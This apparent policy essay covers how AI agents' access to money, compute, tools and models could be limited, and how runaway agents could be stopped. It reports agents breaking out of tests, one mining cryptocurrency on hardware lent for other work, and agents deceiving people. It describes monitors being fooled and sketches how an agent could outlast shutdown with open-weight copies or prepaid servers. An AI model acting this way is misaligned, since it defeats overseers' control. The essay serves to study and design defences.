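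A customer's name still does not show which of their programs is an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each agent an identifier that other parties could use to look up information about it, and using a separate system to tie the agent to a person or company. Hugging Face could have used these in July 2026 to find out whose agents were attacking it.

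Payment companies are building something similar. Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, reports that Visa and Mastercard are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. Goodwin reports that Visa already requires platforms to register with it, verify users' instructions and keep records of transactions if they let agents make payments.

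Identifiers work best for agents whose operators want others to recognise them. An agent that was hiding would leave its identifier off and pass for an ordinary program. Services could refuse all unidentified traffic, but that would also shut out many lawful programs and people who want privacy. Identifiers would still make it easier to search for a hidden agent, because if most honest agents carried them, investigators would have fewer unexplained programs to examine.

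### Suspending access to the model

Companies that sell access to AI models can act faster than a court. They can also act more broadly than a cloud provider, because all the scaffold-only copies of an agent may depend on one account with the model company.

The company must first know which account to suspend. After Hugging Face detected the July attack, OpenAI took about a week to connect the attack to its own agents, even though they were running inside the company. Finding one customer among millions might take longer, although a complaint that included an agent identifier would help.

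An agent may also be able to get a model from another supplier. The attackers who ran up the $14,000 bill bought Anthropic's models from AWS, so an agent suspended by Anthropic could try AWS too unless the two companies shared information. If the agent runs its own copy of an open-weight model, there is no model account to suspend.

### Legal duties and liability

The law mostly affects what companies do before and after an incident. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, for instance, have to assess the risks from access to tools.

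California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Four kinds of incident count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
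- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. None of the runaway bills comes close to $1 billion. An agent could also keep copying itself for months without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt and it had not deceived its developer in the way the law describes. This gap is significant because small escapes that do little harm would be the most useful early warnings.

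*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the European response to the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents as the first test of the AI Act's enforcement. The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

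The act exempts research, and both companies' agents broke out during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the act applies. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption covers the incidents, the law will do little to control testing, where agents have so far taken the most access.

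Liability is clearest for ordinary payments. Suppose a woman in the United States gives an agent her bank login to pay her phone bill, and it also buys a $900 phone. Goodwin considers the law between her and the bank largely settled. Because she supplied the login, the law presumes she authorised the payment, even though the agent did more than she asked. If the agent had used her credit card, she would have more scope to dispute goods she did not accept, and the shop would usually bear the loss. Whether she can recover the money from the company that provided the agent depends on the facts.

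*Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, which Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues wrote for the law firm Fenwick, treats it as unresolved whether giving an agent a login counts as authorisation under the consumer rules. Those rules also do not cover crypto payments. The paper adds that no court has yet tested signed mandates like AP2's.

They also describe a rule that may discourage safety features. A US company that only passes on a user's instructions probably does not need a money transmitter licence, but one that can pause or redirect payments might need a licence in every state where it operates. A start-up could therefore avoid a lot of legal trouble by leaving out the control that would let it stop a runaway agent. Lawmakers could fix this fairly easily by exempting companies that can stop payments but not redirect them.

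There is even less law on break-ins by agents. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) writes that nobody can yet say who is responsible when an agent hacks a company without a person telling it to. Clear liability would give developers and owners a reason to set limits in advance, but it could not stop an agent that was already running.

### Accidents, evasion and a test of both

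The controls that work best against accidents are mostly different from those that work against an agent trying to avoid shutdown.

| Control | Who can use it | When it takes effect | Against an accident | Against an agent evading shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate or wallet limit | Owner, with shops and payment companies | Before payment | Strong, if the limits are sensible | Weak if it has other money |
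| Stablecoin freeze | Issuer | After a legal order | Rarely relevant | Strong for wallets people have found |
| Limits on cloud requests | Account owner | Before a server starts | Strong | Weak outside that account |
| Budget alert | Account owner | Up to a day late, or more | Moderate | Weak if it spends little |
| Identity check | Cloud or payment company | When an account opens | Weak, since the account is genuine | Moderate, as it slows new accounts |
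| Suspension of model access | Seller of the model | Soon after the seller identifies the account | Strong | Strong, unless it has another model |

Most companies could prevent a repeat of the runaway bills with the existing controls in the first and third rows. Evasion is harder to stop because no single company sees all of an agent's accounts. But an agent needs both a server and a model, so it stops once it loses every supplier of either one, even if its other accounts stay open.

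Suppose an agent rents servers from three cloud companies, which take one hour, six hours and four days to respond to a request to shut it down. It buys access to models from two other companies, which take two hours and nine hours to cut it off. The agent stops after nine hours, when the second model company acts, although one of its servers is still running. If it keeps a working copy of an open-weight model on that last server, it survives for four days. Blocking its money might take even longer to stop it, because servers it has already paid for would keep running.

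These response times are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones. An exercise could measure them if several cloud, payment and model companies agreed to take part. A team would release a harmless agent with a small budget, accounts at each company and permission to replace whatever it lost. The people trying to stop it should start with only what a victim would see, such as a few strange requests to a website. They should not get a list of the agent's accounts, because finding those may be the slowest part of the job.

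The organisers would need to record separately how long it took to notice the agent, find its accounts, get authority to act and close each account. If most of the delay came from finding the accounts, agent identifiers and shared records would deserve priority. If it came from waiting for authority, companies would need agreements or laws that let them suspend a suspected agent for a few hours while somebody checked.

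Some of the shutdown requests in the exercise should be fake. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a badly designed kill switch could become a single point of failure, or let an attacker shut down legitimate systems. They prefer several switches controlled by different parties, with milder steps before a complete shutdown. The exercise would be a failure if the companies stopped the agent in ten minutes but also cut off a hospital's payment system.

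The organisers should also keep checking for copies of the agent for several weeks after it appears to have stopped. If it had left one on a cheap server with a month's rent paid, an initial count of zero copies would be wrong.

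## Whether access will keep widening

Spending caps, narrow credentials and approval steps each make an agent slower or less useful, so its owner has a reason to remove them. If most owners eventually remove them, limiting access is a poor long-term defence, however well the limits work today.

### The tools people install

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the broadest picture of what people connect to their agents. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common standard for linking agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that gives agents one or more tools, such as tools for reading a calendar or adding a meeting.

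Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the directory Smithery, and found 73,338 possible servers. After removing duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had starred, Stein had a Claude model discard anything that was not a real server with clearly described tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The model sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

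| Measure | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| The same, for tools from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Public tools of all kinds | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
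| New servers built with an AI agent's help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

The rise from 27% to 65% is in action tools' share of downloads, but they make up only 36% of published tools. Download figures cover just a fifth of the servers, and they count installations, not uses. Stein credits each installation to every tool on the server, so installing a server with nine editing tools and one reading tool adds nine to the action count even if the agent only ever reads. About 90% of server downloads are for software work, where an "action" may be a change to a line of code.

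The number of payment servers grew 34-fold while the total number of tools grew 36-fold, so payment tools seem to have spread about as fast as other tools.

The growth of general-purpose tools is probably a bigger problem for anyone trying to limit access. A company can cap or remove a tool that only transfers money, but a tool that controls a web browser can do almost anything its user could do in that browser. This includes paying, as Fowler discovered when his agent bought eggs with a saved card. Stein warns that reviewing every use of such tools could become arduous.

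There are also signs of restraint. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a person intervened. But the survey covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether the same companies will allow more steps next year.

### Agents that can pay, and people who won't let them

In 2026, payment companies made it easier for agents to spend money. In February, Stripe previewed a way for businesses to charge agents directly in stablecoins through Coinbase's x402, according to ForkLog. In March, Stripe and the payments company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol. In June, Mastercard (2026) introduced Agent Pay for Machines, with Stripe and Coinbase among more than 30 partners. In Mastercard's example, a florist asks an agent to set up a website, and the agent buys the domain name, hosting and images within a budget.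 The ability to pay for hosting, which Mastercard advertises here, is one of the things an agent would need to keep itself running.

These products came with limits. Mastercard's product enforces the spending rules a business sets. Stripe also offers a wallet called Link, which gives agents a one-time card or token backed by the user's own accounts, according to Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay*. Stripe says the user approves each payment. Shopifreaks' *Stripe introduces Link, a consumer digital wallet* (2026) reports that Stripe plans to add spending limits and to loosen the approval step later. People worry about safeguards being weakened in this way, although a firm spending limit may well protect users better than an approval button they press without reading.

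So far, few people use agents to buy things. Visa's chief executive said in October that agent payments were still "very small" compared with the rest of its business (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Research that Mastercard cited in July put agents' share of global online shopping at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, citing the *New York Times*). That is 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier.

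Orders placed by agents have nevertheless grown quickly. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network of merchants as in the 2025 peak season, though the total can still be small because the starting number was close to zero. Forter also found that only 20% of agents' orders went through a protocol designed for commerce by agents. The rest presumably went through ordinary checkouts, where signed mandates offer no protection.

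Counts of x402 payments are misleading. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, made over 280 days on Base, the main blockchain for x402. In 21% of them, the money went back to the same wallet or circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% moved between wallets that appeared to be linked, for example because one source had funded them. Companies that process the payments cover the fees, so inflating the count costs the payer almost nothing. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861, or about $670 a day, to a service they could name, but they estimate that up to $20.3 million could be genuine.

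Shoppers' reluctance helps explain the low numbers. *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, a Forrester survey of online adults in the US, the UK and Canada, found that three-quarters were uncomfortable letting an agent complete a purchase and pay, even within limits they had set themselves. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. Forrester notes that Apple Pay took more than a decade to reach one in four online adults in the US.

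This seems to be good evidence that consumers will widen access slowly, but weaker evidence about businesses, which have more to gain. Visa expects automatic invoice payments to be among the first uses to catch on, and the person whose invoice is paid has no say in whether an agent pays it.

### Compute that agents hand out themselves

An agent inside an AI company does not need a payment card to get computing power, because the company has already paid for the computers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that wide access is most dangerous inside these companies, since agents there help to build and test their successors. The paper comes from Apollo Research and shares authors with the access framework of Stix and colleagues, so the two are not independent.

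They use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research to agents, which first do the work, then review it, then decide what to do next. They report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. The handoff of decisions is the least advanced, and people still make the most consequential ones.

The pressure to widen agents' access comes partly from the time they spend waiting for people. Anthropic has said that its Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time until a person responds. Suppose a job takes an agent one hour of work and four hours of waiting for approvals. Halving the wait cuts the total from five hours to three, which makes the job about 1.7 times as fast. Removing the remaining two hours of waiting then triples its speed, so the last approvals are the most tempting to drop. The real gain would be smaller,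 because a person running ten sessions at once loses little when one pauses, and some of the idle time is due to people taking breaks.

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report how much computing power agents may allocate to experiments without a person's approval, and what access agents have to training runs and evaluations. More computing power lets agents run more and larger experiments and use more helper agents. Pistillo and colleagues would consider this information alongside a measure of how independently the agents work. An agent told to make some code run faster makes only small decisions, but one that can choose a research question and start large experiments could influence how the company trains its next model and tests it for faults.

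They would count the combined allowance of any group of agents able to coordinate, as well as each agent's own. This is sensible because an allowance of eight chips would not look remarkable for one agent, but 30,000 agents with that allowance could together use 240,000 chips without asking.

The figure would be useful but incomplete, because it measures only what agents may use. ROME mined cryptocurrency on hardware that its developers had given it for something else, so a company would also need records of what its agents actually ran. Approval can also be a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their agent was secretly promoting. They suggest adding deliberately flawed proposals to the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. They propose disclosing the allowance without capping it, so governments would still have to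 decide how much is too much.

### Rogue deployments that people could still stop

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) is still the best outside evidence on what agents could do with this kind of access. It found that small rogue deployments were plausible but highly robust ones were not. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to stop it. They were much worse at stealth and at predicting an opponent's moves than at writing software.

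A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors, which see a model's written reasoning, did not see the researcher's private notes. If they had, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken drastic steps to gain lasting power, though agents often overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish hard tasks.

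This was the situation in February and March 2026, and METR did not expect it to last long. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July still fit this pattern, because OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening.

The reassuring half of METR's finding therefore depends on someone checking for problems. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for possible harm, and people review about 50, or one in 2,000. Other AI systems filter and summarise the rest. Many of the flags are surely false alarms, but a company cannot begin a determined shutdown of something its filters have dismissed.

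### Apollo's "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues argue in five steps that rising capability and widening access will eventually produce a "state of vulnerability". In this state, some AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong.

1. AI systems become more capable, and economic and strategic pressure leads people to give them more access. A system may also take some for itself.
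2. At some point, a fault in one system could be enough to cause loss of control. The fault could be misalignment or a pure malfunction.
3. Nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction during its working life.
4. Safeguards may hold off the harm for a while, but every change to the system, its access or its use renews the risk.
5. Most paths from the state of vulnerability therefore end in loss of control.

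The last step of the argument relies on a diagram of possible futures. Stix and colleagues describe the exercise as speculation and attach no probabilities to the branches, so the number of branches leading to an outcome doesn't show how likely it is.

Probabilities make the claim's assumptions easier to see. If the risk of loss of control is *p* every year, the chance of at least one case in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses three invented rates, one of which starts at 1% and halves each year as safeguards improve.

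| Yearly risk | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1%, constant | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1%, halving each year | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If the yearly risk of losing control stays constant, however small it is, loss of control becomes almost certain eventually, but it may never happen if the risk falls quickly enough. The claim that most paths end badly therefore depends on the risk not falling that quickly. Stix and colleagues give reasons to fear that it won't, such as the possibility that access keeps widening faster than safeguards improve, but they don't demonstrate it.

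Also, only some malfunctions would lead to disaster, and fewer still if another system or an engineer could reverse the damage. An agent that controls a power grid could misprint the date on a report every day for ten years without harming anyone. Stix and colleagues therefore go too far when they write as if avoiding loss of control would require a system to work perfectly throughout its life.

The strongest point Stix and colleagues make is that a decade without disaster would barely help anyone tell a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. The chance of ten years without disaster is 99% at the lower risk and 90% at the higher. Companies might still take such a decade as a reason to relax their limits further. This is a good argument for keeping the limits, even if one rejects the forecast. Stix and colleagues themselves allow that layers of safeguards might hold off loss of control indefinitely.

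### Liability, insurance and bad experience

A more hopeful view is that companies will limit agents' access out of self-interest. A firm whose agent wipes a customer's records may face a lawsuit, and its insurer may demand spending caps and tested backups before renewing the policy. Competitors will read about the case and may become more cautious. Amazon began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems after the Kiro incident, and the operator of the DN42 agent decided to use a restricted key next time. Consumers in Forrester's survey named errors and liability among their main worries.

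This probably works for ordinary accidents. Suppose giving an agent wide access would save a company worth $20 million about $300,000 a year, but would carry a 10% yearly chance of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so a sensible owner would decline, and an insurer would charge more than the access would save.

Now suppose the access carries a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1.4 billion of damage to other people. The expected harm is $1.4 million a year, far more than the saving. But the company cannot lose more than the $20 million it has, so its own expected loss is only $20,000, and it grants the access. Liability is therefore weakest as a deterrent against the disasters that count as loss of control. Insurance has a similar gap if the policy covers only part of the damage, and companies can learn little from experience about events that have not happened yet.

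AI companies gain from wide access and fear falling behind each other. Narayanan and Kapoor once expected companies to widen access cautiously, but after this year's incidents they conceded that they had been too confident.

Some limits should remain anyway because they rarely slow agents down. A spending cap, for instance, has no effect on an agent's speed until the agent reaches it. An approval step causes a delay every time it is used, and the same delay holds up more work as agents get faster. Companies will probably drop approvals first, so they need to have automatic limits in place before then.
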